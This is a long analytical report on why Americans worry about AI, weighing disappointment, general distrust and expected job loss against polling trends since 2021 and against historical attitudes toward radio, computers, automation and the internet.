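# Public anxiety about AI: a reasonable response to unmet promises, or distrust of technology in general?

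## Three explanations of public worry about AI

People in many rich countries tell pollsters they are uneasy about artificial intelligence (AI), software that can write, draw, program and advise, and about the companies that build it. They worry about jobs, privacy and electricity bills, among other things, and some worry about the survival of humanity. In the United States this unease has grown since 2021, over the same period that chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions in ordinary language, became everyday tools.

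At the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of US adults use chatbots. A few months later, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 52% feel more concerned than excited about AI. Age patterns suggest that these groups overlap substantially, though the two percentages alone would allow almost no overlap. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI and are also the most likely to expect it to harm society. The pattern extends beyond the US. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gault (2026) reported Gallup's finding that wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful, which Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West".

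The reliability of such figures depends on how the pollster found the respondents. Pew uses a probability sample, recruiting people at random, so it can calculate the likely error. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points either way for its June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, meaning that about 95 in 100 such surveys would come that close to the whole population's answer. Ipsos also keeps a probability-based panel, which Ipsos (2026) used for a poll on AI at work. Many cheaper polls use an opt-in panel of people who signed themselves up. For Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, researchers bought a nonprobability online sample with quotas for traits such as age and region, then reweighted the answers to match the population. Reweighting corrects only for the traits the researchers include. People who volunteer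 for online surveys may be more at ease with computers than others of their age and schooling, which could bias a poll about AI. An opt-in poll can show that most people hold a view, but it is poorly suited to detecting a shift of three points.

### Disappointment and general distrust

Two explanations dominate the commentary. The disappointment explanation is that people worry about AI because they never received the benefits that companies promised from AI or from earlier digital products. The general-distrust explanation is that people have lost faith in technology, in institutions or in the direction of life, and would be wary of AI whatever it did.

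The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the plainest version of the disappointment view. In *The growing AI backlash* (May 2026), he writes that generative AI, which produces text and images, has hurt more than it has helped, and that nobody should be surprised if people have had enough. Branch (2026), in a newspaper column, blames "years of extraction and broken promises" and doubts that any company fellowship or training academy could repair the damage. The programmer Stephen Diehl, in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, argues that companies earlier sold social media as a tool of connection, cryptocurrency as financial freedom and gig work as entrepreneurship, and that after those episodes nobody owes the next grand promise the benefit of the doubt. He also calls the demonstrated uses of AI too limited to outweigh its harms. That claim is out of date, but his argument about the industry's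 record does not depend on it.

Users report benefits from AI, which counts against this view. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of US adults say chatbots help their productivity and only 5% say chatbots hurt it. A defender could answer that the industry promised cures and abundance, but people got help writing emails faster. Only 8% in the same survey said chatbots make them happier, which gives that reply some support.

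The case for general distrust comes in two versions that do not fit together very well. The first is about technology. In Digital Native's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, an investor argues that AI had bad timing, because everyone wanted to work at Google a decade earlier, but by the time ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, scandals over Facebook's handling of personal data and research on Instagram's effect on mental health had turned the public against the whole industry. The second is about life in general. James Poulos, editor at large of the conservative outlet Blaze Media, thinks that Americans have largely made their peace with smartphones and social media. In his account, the period of the COVID lockdowns did the real damage, with its inflation, exhausted savings and vanishing prospects of a middle-class life. AI arrived afterwards and became "the perfect scapegoat", because people feel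 that they can fight it but not their own downward mobility. If the investor is right, dislike of AI should go with dislike of social media, whereas Poulos's account implies that it should go with money trouble and a bleak view of the future, even among people who are fond of their phones.

Some cross-country evidence supports the idea that people's wider outlook matters. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples to the question of whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The strongest predictor of a favourable answer was science optimism, the general belief that science and technology make the world better, and it was among the leading predictors in every sample. Because the answers were collected at one moment, they cannot show whether people's outlook shapes their view of AI or AI now shapes their outlook. When the paper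 grouped respondents into eleven types by their other values, the share who thought well of AI ranged only from 49% to 62% across the types, and most of the disagreement lay within them.

Against the idea that the public always greets new technology this way, the economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, argued in June 2026 that the hostility is special to AI. He cites older Pew surveys in which Americans thought well of computers in 1999 and of technology companies in 2015. He then gives five reasons for the change:

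- The companies themselves forecast terrible things, partly to impress investors and partly to frighten businesses into buying.
- People feel that AI is compulsory. Employers push staff to use it, and Google built it into its search engine without an option to turn it off.
- Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, take land, water and electricity in plain sight. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans said that they would oppose one in their neighbourhood.
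- Technology companies had already lost the public's trust, through the harms of social media and through what Krugman calls "enshittification", the steady worsening of products that people once liked.
- People associate AI with a handful of very rich men and expect it to make wealth more concentrated.

The list is persuasive, but it does not quite support the claim that the hostility is special. By Krugman's own account the goodwill was gone by 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, and whatever ill will AI inherited from Facebook and Google is not about AI. His older surveys asked about computers and companies, so they are only loosely comparable with a forecast of AI's effect on society. They do make it hard to believe that Americans dislike every new technology on arrival, but they are consistent with the techlash, the journalists' term for a loss of public goodwill towards large technology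 companies that began in the mid-2010s.

The complaints about compulsion and data centres fit the disappointment view best, because people bear these burdens without seeing much of the gain. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), writers at MIT Technology Review also put compulsion first, believing that people resent the companies' relentless push more than the technology. Even these complaints are hard to classify. A writer in the conservative magazine City Journal describes the critics' shared conviction as the belief that the AI industry takes much more than it gives, which sounds like disappointment, but then classes it as a special case of an old suspicion of all wealthy industrialists.

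### Fear that the forecasts will come true

*The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It*, published in City Journal in February 2026, argues that most of the fears are mistaken. It uses "techlash" to cover opposition to driverless taxis and data centres as well as to AI. Car accidents kill more than 40,000 people a year in the United States, and research has found that Waymo's driverless taxis are up to 96% less likely than human drivers to be in crashes that injure someone. Data centres use about 0.04% of the country's fresh water. The article considers their electricity use, at 4% of the national total and rising, a more legitimate worry, and proposes deregulating supply to meet it. On jobs, it cites a survey of 6,000 business leaders, who expect AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years while productivity rises by 1.4%.

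City Journal's figures on water and road safety are good evidence against the fears it addresses. Its employment figure is weaker evidence. It is a three-year forecast by executives, whereas the 71% of Americans who told McClain and Park that AI will mean fewer jobs were asked about the next twenty years, so both groups could be right.

According to a third explanation, expected harm, people are neither disappointed by AI nor distrustful of technology in general, but worried because they believe AI makers' own forecasts of harm, above all of lost jobs. City Journal and Krugman, who would disagree about most things, both point to the prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. City Journal remarks that when Senator Bernie Sanders warns of catastrophe for workers, he is repeating what some of the people building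 AI have said.

Disappointment with AI and the expectation of harm from it can both lead people to tell a poll that they are "more concerned than excited". But someone who thinks AI does too little for them should welcome news of a much better system, while someone who expects to lose a job to it should find the same news alarming. This fear of job loss is common. In June 2026, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reported that 53% had that fear, spread fairly evenly across ages, sexes and levels of education. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026), using online panels, found 79% concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, even though voters did not see those losses as an immediate threat.

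Several people who accept this explanation think the forecasts are wrong. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe their products may wreck the economy or kill everyone, they should stop at once, and if they don't believe this, they are frightening millions of people for money. But a company may believe the warnings and keep building because it thinks others would build the same thing less carefully, a defence Newport knows and finds absurd. His complaint also assumes that the warnings frighten the public, which is open to some doubt. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, participants read forecasts that gave different dates for the automation of jobs, and only the 2060 forecast significantly raised their worry about losing work. The researchers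 suggest that people may have found the nearer dates less credible.

A person can also fear losing their job to AI without believing that AI works well. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, one speaker argued that over two centuries of automation, what managers can do with a machine has mattered more than how powerful it is. They may use it to justify layoffs they already wanted, or to sell worse goods at a lower price. A worker who expects this is both disappointed in AI and afraid of it.

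### What "rational" can mean

Whether the public's worry about AI is reasonable depends on which of three standards a writer uses, and much of the disagreement comes from writers switching between them.

By one standard, a worry is rational if the belief behind it fits the evidence. City Journal applies this standard, and the fear about water fits the evidence poorly. Beliefs about the job market of the 2040s are harder to judge because the evidence does not exist yet. Most people must rely on testimony, and it is not foolish to believe a company that says its own product will cause harm, since companies usually say the opposite. Krugman's account of the motive weakens that inference, because if dire forecasts attract investors, they are also sales pitches, and a careful listener would discount them.

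Another standard is whether distrust is a sound inference from how companies have behaved. Diehl calls the distrust "well-earned". In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners, based on the last twenty years of technology. The inference is strongest where the company is the same. A person who watched Facebook mishandle personal data has a direct reason to be careful with a chatbot from Meta, its owner. The inference applies less well to a hospital that uses AI to read scans. Flanders and Nungsari, reviewing earlier research, similarly distinguish trust in an AI system's competence from trust in its maker, in regulators and in scientists. They say good policy should seek trust that matches demonstrated trustworthiness, since more trust is not always better.

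The remaining standard is self-interest. A worry can serve a person's interests even when a technology benefits people on average. The usual example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts that the machines could match the output of many workers and threatened to make years of training worthless. Digital Native suggests that the weavers probably saw that society would gain in the end but that they would lose at once.

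Suppose, as an invented example, that AI raises the incomes of 90 people in every 100 by 10% and cuts the incomes of the other ten by 60%. The average change is (90 × 10 − 10 × 60) ÷ 100, a gain of 3%. People who know they are among the ten have a reason to object, but so may people who don't know which group they will fall into. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, which makes welfare the logarithm of income. The expected change in welfare is then 0.9 × ln 1.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.4, or about −0.006, which is equivalent to a certain loss of about 0.6% of income. Insurance or compensation for the losers could reverse this result, which may be why the lack of a government plan worries so many of Blue Rose's respondents.

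By this standard, some of City Journal's evidence does not support its argument. A drivers' group cheered when New York's governor dropped a plan for driverless taxis, and the magazine describes the group as an incumbent interest exploiting other people's fears. That may well be true, but the drivers are also right about what driverless taxis would do to their work, and fewer road deaths do not change that.

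The question "a reasonable response or general distrust?" therefore combines two separate issues: what causes a worry and whether it is justified. General distrust can be a fair conclusion from experience, and disappointment can be unfair, as when someone judges today's AI by a chatbot they tried once in 2023. A useful test of whether distrust is reasonable is whether it responds to evidence. People whose distrust comes from how companies have behaved should soften towards a company that behaves well, or towards a product with a different owner and purpose. People who are discontented with life in general may not. A single poll cannot separate the two groups, because both give the same low score when asked whether they trust technology companies.

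### What each explanation predicts

Comparisons across people, over time and in experiments can better distinguish the three explanations. The predictions below are tendencies, and all three explanations could be partly true. The row on use needs the most careful interpretation because people who already like AI are more likely to take it up, so satisfied users may have liked it before they started. Employees whose managers require it may also use it daily and resent it.

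| | Disappointment | General distrust | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Worry is lower among people who benefit from using it, and higher among those who tried it and gained little | Use makes little difference between people with the same outlook | Worry may rise with use, as people see what AI can do |
| Job exposure | Little effect, unless AI has already made the job worse | Little effect | Worry is highest where AI could do most of the job |
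| Views of other technologies | Worry goes with bad experience of particular products, such as social media | Worry goes with a low opinion of technology, institutions or life in general | People can like other technologies and still fear AI |
| Timing | Worry builds as promises fail, and eases when benefits arrive | Worry follows an earlier loss of trust, and starts high | Worry jumps after new abilities or alarming forecasts |
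| New information | Proof of real benefits reduces worry | Facts about AI change little | Credible forecasts of harm raise worry; protection for workers reduces it |

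## How attitudes to AI have changed since 2021

In November 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Pew asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. It has repeated the question every year, so the answers can be used to test timing. The table shows, in percentages, the answers that McClain and Park published in August 2026 and the share of adults who told Pew that they use ChatGPT, which comes from Gottfried and colleagues.

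| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | – |
| 2022 | 15 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | – |
| 2023 | 10 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 18 |
| 2024 | 11 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 23 |
| 2025 | 10 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 34 |
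| 2026 | 9 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 44 |

Concern among all adults rose by 15 points over the period, with 14 of them coming between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. The difference between two surveys is less certain than either result alone, because both surveys have sampling error. If each has a margin of 1.8 points, the margin on the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. Pew therefore cannot distinguish the two-point rise between 2025 and 2026 from no change.

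That total stayed flat because large changes among younger and older adults offset each other. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park focus mainly on the young, but the older group's concern has now fallen in three surveys in a row. Adults under 30 began as the least worried group, with a quarter of them more excited than concerned, but by 2026 that share had fallen to 11%.

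Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out a weakness at the start of the series. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples of what they do. The current version just says "artificial intelligence (AI)". Speech recognition is fairly harmless, so the old wording may have drawn milder answers and exaggerated the rise. The changes since 2023 do not depend on the old wording.

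Answers to other Pew questions changed while answers to this one stayed about the same. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in October 2026, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported sharp rises in the shares who expect AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years, with young adults driving both. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that young adults have also grown more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health. The main question may be too blunt to pick this up, because someone who already answers "more concerned than excited" can become much more worried without changing their answer.

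### Two years of improvement and a reversal

Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, equal amounts of each, or more good than harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who said more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The latest figure comes from a survey of 3,270 adults in May 2026. Pew's total also fell between 2023 and 2025, but by too little to mean much on its own.

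The improvement did not last as long among adults under 30. The share of them who saw more harm than good in AI was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share with no trust at all that businesses would use AI responsibly also rose in the last year, from 29% to 41%.

Gallup's respondents also rate AI's abilities more highly than they did in 2023. The share who say that AI is worse than a person has dropped by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. This counts against the disappointment explanation, because people who feel let down by a technology are unlikely to raise their estimate of its abilities. Public anxiety alongside higher ratings fits better with a fear that AI will be good enough to do real damage. Still, respondents rated AI below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both years, so disappointment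 may play some part.

In its telephone polls, Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in "your day-to-day life", and offers no middle answer. In April 2025, 44% said more harm and 38% said more good. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports 55% and 34% from a March poll of 1,397 adults. Pessimism rose by 11 points but optimism fell by only four, because the share with no opinion dropped from 18% to 11%. Much of the change may therefore have come from undecided people making up their minds, mostly against AI. Over the same year, people's views of how much AI was already affecting their daily lives hardly changed.

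The rise then stopped. A September release with the same title, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives 53% and 34%.

In Rutgers surveys, the share of respondents who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. Anger, unlike worry, usually needs somebody to blame, so the rise may reflect grievances against companies more than fear of the future. This evidence is weaker than Pew's or Gallup's because both Rutgers surveys used opt-in samples, of 4,767 and 5,154 adults. The 11-point rise is large, and a constant bias would not affect it, but the mix of people who answer online surveys may have shifted as AI spread. Roser excludes opt-in polls altogether, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, when Pew's randomly recruited panel found 3%.

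### What the wording changes

Roser compared five US surveys from 2026, all with probability samples: Pew's, Gallup's, Quinnipiac's, Ipsos's for ABC News and the Washington Post, and the University of Pennsylvania's, published as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In all five, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. Ipsos found that 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. The next table compares four of Roser's five surveys with two other questions that Pew asked in February 2026. The figures are percentages, and those who were unsure make up the rest.

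| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, June | Their feelings about AI in daily life | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does harm or good | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 40 | 31 | 16 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 39 | 35 | 18 |
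| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Impact on them personally over 20 years | 31 | 27 | 23 |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm or good in their daily lives | 55 | None offered | 34 |

Two separate samples gave nearly the same answers to the two nearly identical questions about the impact on the country, which is a good sign for the methods. The last two rows are about people's own lives, and most of the difference between them is probably due to the loss of the middle answer, "equally positive and negative". People who would have chosen it had to pick a side, so the positive and negative shares both grew.

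The middle answer explains only part of the difference between Pew's results. Worriers outnumbered enthusiasts by nearly six to one when Pew asked about feelings, but the ratio was about four to three when it asked what AI would do to people personally. Either ratio can be cited accurately, so the impression readers get depends on which question is reported.

Questions that make people choose between concern and excitement also miss those who feel both. When Quinnipiac asked about the two separately in March, 80% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned and 35% were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

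Attitudes can even turn from negative to positive when people are asked about a particular use of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 13 areas, and in 12 of them more people expected a negative impact than a positive one. The exception was medical research, where 57% expected good and 16% expected harm. People who were wary of AI regardless of its use would be unlikely to make so large an exception.

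### Use grew while worry stayed level

Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, and its figure for ChatGPT use more than doubled in three years. Changes in the questions may explain part of the growth. Before 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about these tools whether they had ever used one. The 2026 survey asked about current use, though that change should if anything have lowered the figure, since some people try a chatbot once and give up.

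Other pollsters also found that AI use had grown. In the Rutgers surveys, the share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, and in Quinnipiac's, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in eleven months. But the share who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they used AI almost every day fell from 22% in late winter 2026 to 16% that summer. School holidays might explain some of the drop, which was steepest among adults under 30, but older people also reported less use.

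Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults who had taken up ChatGPT rose by 26 percentage points, while the share more concerned than excited about AI ended where it began. Wider use has neither calmed nor visibly alarmed the public as a whole, although Pew's age pattern could suggest that it has caused alarm, since young people use these tools most and their worry has grown most.

### Launches, layoffs and elections

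The one large jump in Pew's series coincides with the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. This is good evidence against the view that anxiety about AI is only distrust of technology in general. Americans had soured on technology companies well before 2021, yet that year 45% still felt equally concerned and excited about AI. Something about AI itself probably changed their minds. In the spring of 2023, leading AI researchers also began warning in public that AI might cause human extinction, and a yearly survey cannot show whether people reacted to ChatGPT, the warnings or both.

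Later launches affected public attitudes much less. AI systems improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, yet Pew's measure stayed flat and the share of Gallup respondents who saw more harm than good in AI fell. If each new ability caused fresh alarm, as the expected-harm explanation suggests, concern should have risen in those years.

Disappointment does not explain the timing of the change in attitudes well either. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower. But the question was about progress, not benefits, so someone could be impressed by the pace and still feel that they had not benefited.

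Job news gives a sharper test because the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed people before and after a round of layoffs. In April 2026, Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs on a single day, and The Next Web (2026) reported that both named investment in AI as the reason. Annenberg surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times.

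Interviewing the same people twice makes a change easier to detect. People who were pessimistic in March tend to be pessimistic in July, which reduces the error in the estimated change. Among the 1,241 people interviewed twice, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. General pessimism is therefore unlikely to have risen by more than two or three points. The layoffs may have made people more afraid about work in particular, but Annenberg did not ask about that in both waves.

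Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12.5 points among the same respondents, from roughly half to about six in ten. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons, 72% mentioned electricity costs and 64% water use. People quickly turned against a burden they could see on their bills, but their view of AI's effect on the country did not worsen. This looks like a judgement about a particular cost, which broadly fits the disappointment explanation, and it suggests that opposition to data centres is partly separate from the national mood about AI.

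Politics also influenced people's attitudes. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be worried in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The national figure was 52% in 2023, which would put Republicans near 60% and Democrats near 45%. Republicans took over the White House between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* shows that by June 2025 the parties were level, with Republicans at 50% and Democrats at 51%. A year later, Democrats were ahead by 56% to 49%, according to Roser's figures.

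Rutgers found the same partisan reversal on a different question. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at 46%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this fear rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

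The party figures are the closest these surveys come to testing general mood, and they are the best support so far for the general-distrust explanation. What people tell pollsters about AI seems to depend partly on who is running the country. Democrats may also be reacting to how close some AI executives have grown to the administration, in which case they would be judging the makers of AI and not just expressing a general mood. Either way, the changes in the two parties' levels of worry mostly offset each other, so politics is much better at explaining which people are worried than how many.

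### What repeated snapshots cannot show

Apart from Annenberg's panel, these trends compare one cross-section of the public with another. Pew recruits from a standing panel, so some people answer in more than one year, but its published series compares whole samples. Flat worry and rising use could equally mean that new users are growing calmer while non-users become alarmed, or the opposite.

Age groups are also hard to compare over time because their members change. Of the twelve year-groups aged 18 to 29 in 2021, five have aged out by 2026 and five younger ones have come in. If this turnover alone had produced the rise from 31% to 55%, with the seven year-groups present both times staying at 31%, the newcomers' share would have to be (55 − 7/12 × 31) ÷ (5/12), or about 89%. No age group in any of these surveys comes close to that on a comparable question, so a good many young adults must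 have become more worried since 2021. The surveys cannot show which ones, or whether they had used chatbots, lost a job or joined a campaign in the meantime.

Individual opinions are also less settled than the averages suggest. Annenberg asked the same people about AI's impact on the country twice, only about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly. Some of the shift is noise from people who hesitate between "somewhat negative" and "equal" and choose differently each time. Some may be real changes of opinion in both directions, which a yearly poll would show as no change.

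## What people thought of earlier technologies

Pollsters have been asking Americans about new machines since the 1950s. Most of the answers contradict the common belief that every new technology caused the kind of rising worry that AI has caused since 2021.

The widest comparison comes from Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999), in which interviewers asked 1,546 adults whether various changes from the past 100 years and the past ten had been for the better, been for the worse, or made little difference. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 2,177 members of an opt-in panel rated the effects of six technologies on society, from very positive to very negative. The table compares the results, in percentages. Pew asked about mobile phones and YouGov about smartphones.

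| | Better (Pew, 1999) | Worse (Pew, 1999) | Positive (YouGov, 2026) | Negative (YouGov, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 96 | 1 | – | – |
| Car | 91 | 6 | – | – |
| Computer | 87 | 8 | 77 | 5 |
| Television | 73 | 21 | 56 | 15 |
| Email | 71 | 9 | – | – |
| Internet | 69 | 18 | 65 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 66 | 22 | 61 | 21 |
| Nuclear energy | 48 | 30 | – | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 19 | 63 | – | – |
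| AI | – | – | 29 | 43 |
| Social media | – | – | 26 | 53 |

Americans in 1999 did not approve of everything new. Half called telemarketing a change for the worse, and only 15% viewed the cloning of sheep favorably. Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* identified nuclear weapons and nuclear power as the century's unpopular inventions, which people disliked for obvious reasons. Yet more Americans still considered nuclear energy a change for the better than for the worse, two decades after the accident at Three Mile Island and thirteen years after Chernobyl. AI had a lower rating than that in 2026, though it had not caused a comparable disaster.

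William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles at Queen's University Belfast, says he cannot remember "a boom with such active hostility to it" (*Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, reprinted in The Star from The New York Times). He says electricity, bicycles and cars aroused hopes as well as fears, and AI is unusual for how little enthusiasm it attracts. There were no opinion polls when bicycles arrived, so his judgement rests on what people wrote at the time, and enthusiasts may have written more than others. But it agrees with the polls that do exist.

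According to the same article, sellers of earlier inventions promised that radio would bring "perpetual peace on earth" and that television would create so much sympathy between cultures that war would end. Neither ended war, yet 96% of Americans thought well of radio in 1999. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the disappointment explanation, because the extravagant promises did no lasting harm to radio's reputation once people had music and news at home. However, hardly anyone may have remembered the promises by 1999.

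### Hindsight and forecasts

Nearly everything on Pew's lists was familiar by the time Pew asked about it. Radio had been in American homes for some seventy years, and most of the people who hated it at first had since changed their minds or died. Most questions about AI concern the next ten or twenty years, so people have to imagine the effects, and a lost job is easier to imagine than a cure that nobody has found yet. This difference must explain some of why people rate AI less favorably than radio and the car.

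Answers were less positive when Pew asked in 1999 about where technology was heading. Given two statements to choose between, 55% said that growing reliance on technology was good because it made life easier, and 39% said it was bad because people would become too dependent and life too complicated. The share who called the pace of technological change a major threat to the country rose from 29% in 1996 to 35% in 1999. The share who expected science and technology to play a major role in making life better also rose, from 77% to 89%.

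The 1999 question, like Quinnipiac's about AI in daily life, made people choose between good and bad, with no middle answer. "Good" led by 16 points for technology in general in 1999, while "bad" led by 21 points for AI in March 2026. The wordings differ too much for the exact size of the gap to mean much, but a gap remains when people are asked about the future instead of the past.

YouGov has in effect asked about AI itself both ways. In the poll in the table, from February and March 2026, 29% called the effects of AI so far positive. In *AI poll results* (2026), dated the start of April, 31% expected its effects to be positive. The two-point difference is well within the margin of error. But people may not keep the two questions apart, since anyone who thinks AI has barely begun will probably answer a question about its past effects by guessing at its future ones.

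### Automation before AI

People who say the public has always feared machines often have the automation scare of the 1960s in mind. The federal government took the scare seriously enough to set up a national commission in 1964. *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, quotes the commission's conclusion that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

Workers themselves seem to have been calmer. In a 1965 Louis Harris poll, recounted in Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, 8% of Americans felt threatened by automation at work and more than three in four thought it would make no difference. In an article from the same era, FEE, a free-market advocacy group, complained that union leaders had turned automation into a "modern bogey-man" and cited a poll of more than a thousand factory workers, most of whom wanted more new and improved machines. The second result deserves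 less trust because an advocacy group is likely to cite polls that support its position.

The 8% in Harris's 1965 poll is far below the 53% who told Reuters in June 2026 that AI could put someone in their household out of work. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since Harris asked about people's own jobs and Reuters asked about anyone in the household at some later date. The job market may explain another part. According to *Trend across time*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, agencies, think tanks and news organisations began polling on technological unemployment in the 1980s, when unemployment was fairly high. The National Science Foundation then asked eight times in twenty years whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they destroyed. Jobs were plentiful in 1965, so the low figure from that year doesn't prove that Americans were calm about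 machines in general.

Computers also made people anxious for a time. Around 1970, North Americans tended to see them either as useful tools or as awesome thinking machines, and about ten years later Australians told researchers they worried about computers taking jobs, dehumanising people and controlling their lives. By 1999, 87% of Americans thought the computer had been a change for the better. This is the best historical support for the view that fear of AI will pass, but it is incomplete because the worries and the later approval come from different countries, and nobody asked the same population the same question throughout.

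A closer precedent for today's worry dates from October 2017, five years before ChatGPT. *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017) reported that Americans felt more worry than enthusiasm about coming automation, from driverless vehicles to machines doing many human jobs. Chatbots could not have disappointed anyone by then. The finding fits the expected-harm explanation, that forecasts alone can frighten people, but it also fits general distrust of technology, since the techlash had started.

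### The internet when half the country used it

The internet is the fairest comparison for AI because Pew surveyed Americans about it early in its spread. In the spring of 1999, 51% of American adults went online, up from about 14% in 1995. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026. At that point in each technology's spread, 69% called the internet a change for the better and 18% a change for the worse, while 29% called AI's effects positive and 43% called them negative.

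Pew's respondents spoke to an interviewer, while YouGov's answered online, where people tend to be blunter. This difference cannot explain much of the gap, because the internet still got 65% on the same YouGov panel in the same weeks.

In the early years of the internet, most people liked computers and technology, though many worried about privacy. In Pew Research Center's *1998 Technology Survey* (1998), 61% said that they liked computers and technology, 26% had mixed feelings, and only 6% disliked them, while 54% worried at least somewhat that computers and technology were being used to invade their privacy. People could also ignore the internet, which made it easier to like. Of the adults who did not go online, 57% were not at all worried about missing out, and 17% worried a great deal or a fair amount. By contrast, Krugman and others report complaints that employers and software companies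 force AI on people.

Perhaps Americans were happier in the late 1990s and would have welcomed AI warmly then too. Pew's survey allows a rough test, because Pew had asked people twice before whether they liked computers and had also tracked how they felt about the country. The figures are percentages.

| | Satisfied with the way things are going in the country | Like computers and technology |
|---|---|---|
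| Early 1994 | 24 | 65 |
| June 1995 | 25 | 64 |
| November 1998 | 46 | 61 |

Satisfaction with the country nearly doubled, while liking for computers fell slightly. In 1994, too, only 21% of Americans trusted the federal government to do the right thing always or most of the time. So a public can be unhappy with its country, distrust its government and still like new technology. This counts against Poulos's version of the general-distrust explanation, in which AI is a scapegoat for disappointment with life at large. But three readings from one decade can't rule it out for the 2020s, when the causes of the unhappiness are different and technology companies are far bigger.

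Age differences also ran the other way, with younger people more positive about new technology. In 1999, three-quarters of people under 50 thought the internet was a change for the better, compared with barely half of those aged 65 or over. The Center for the Digital Future's *Is the world a better place because of new communications technologies?* (2019) reports a similar pattern in 2018, when 61% of under-18s said these technologies had made the world better and 10% said worse, compared with 48% and 22% of people aged 18 to 34. Those teenagers are now in their early to mid twenties, in the age group whose concern about AI has risen fastest in Pew's surveys. If they have soured on technology in general, they have done so since 2018.

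### A slow loss of enthusiasm

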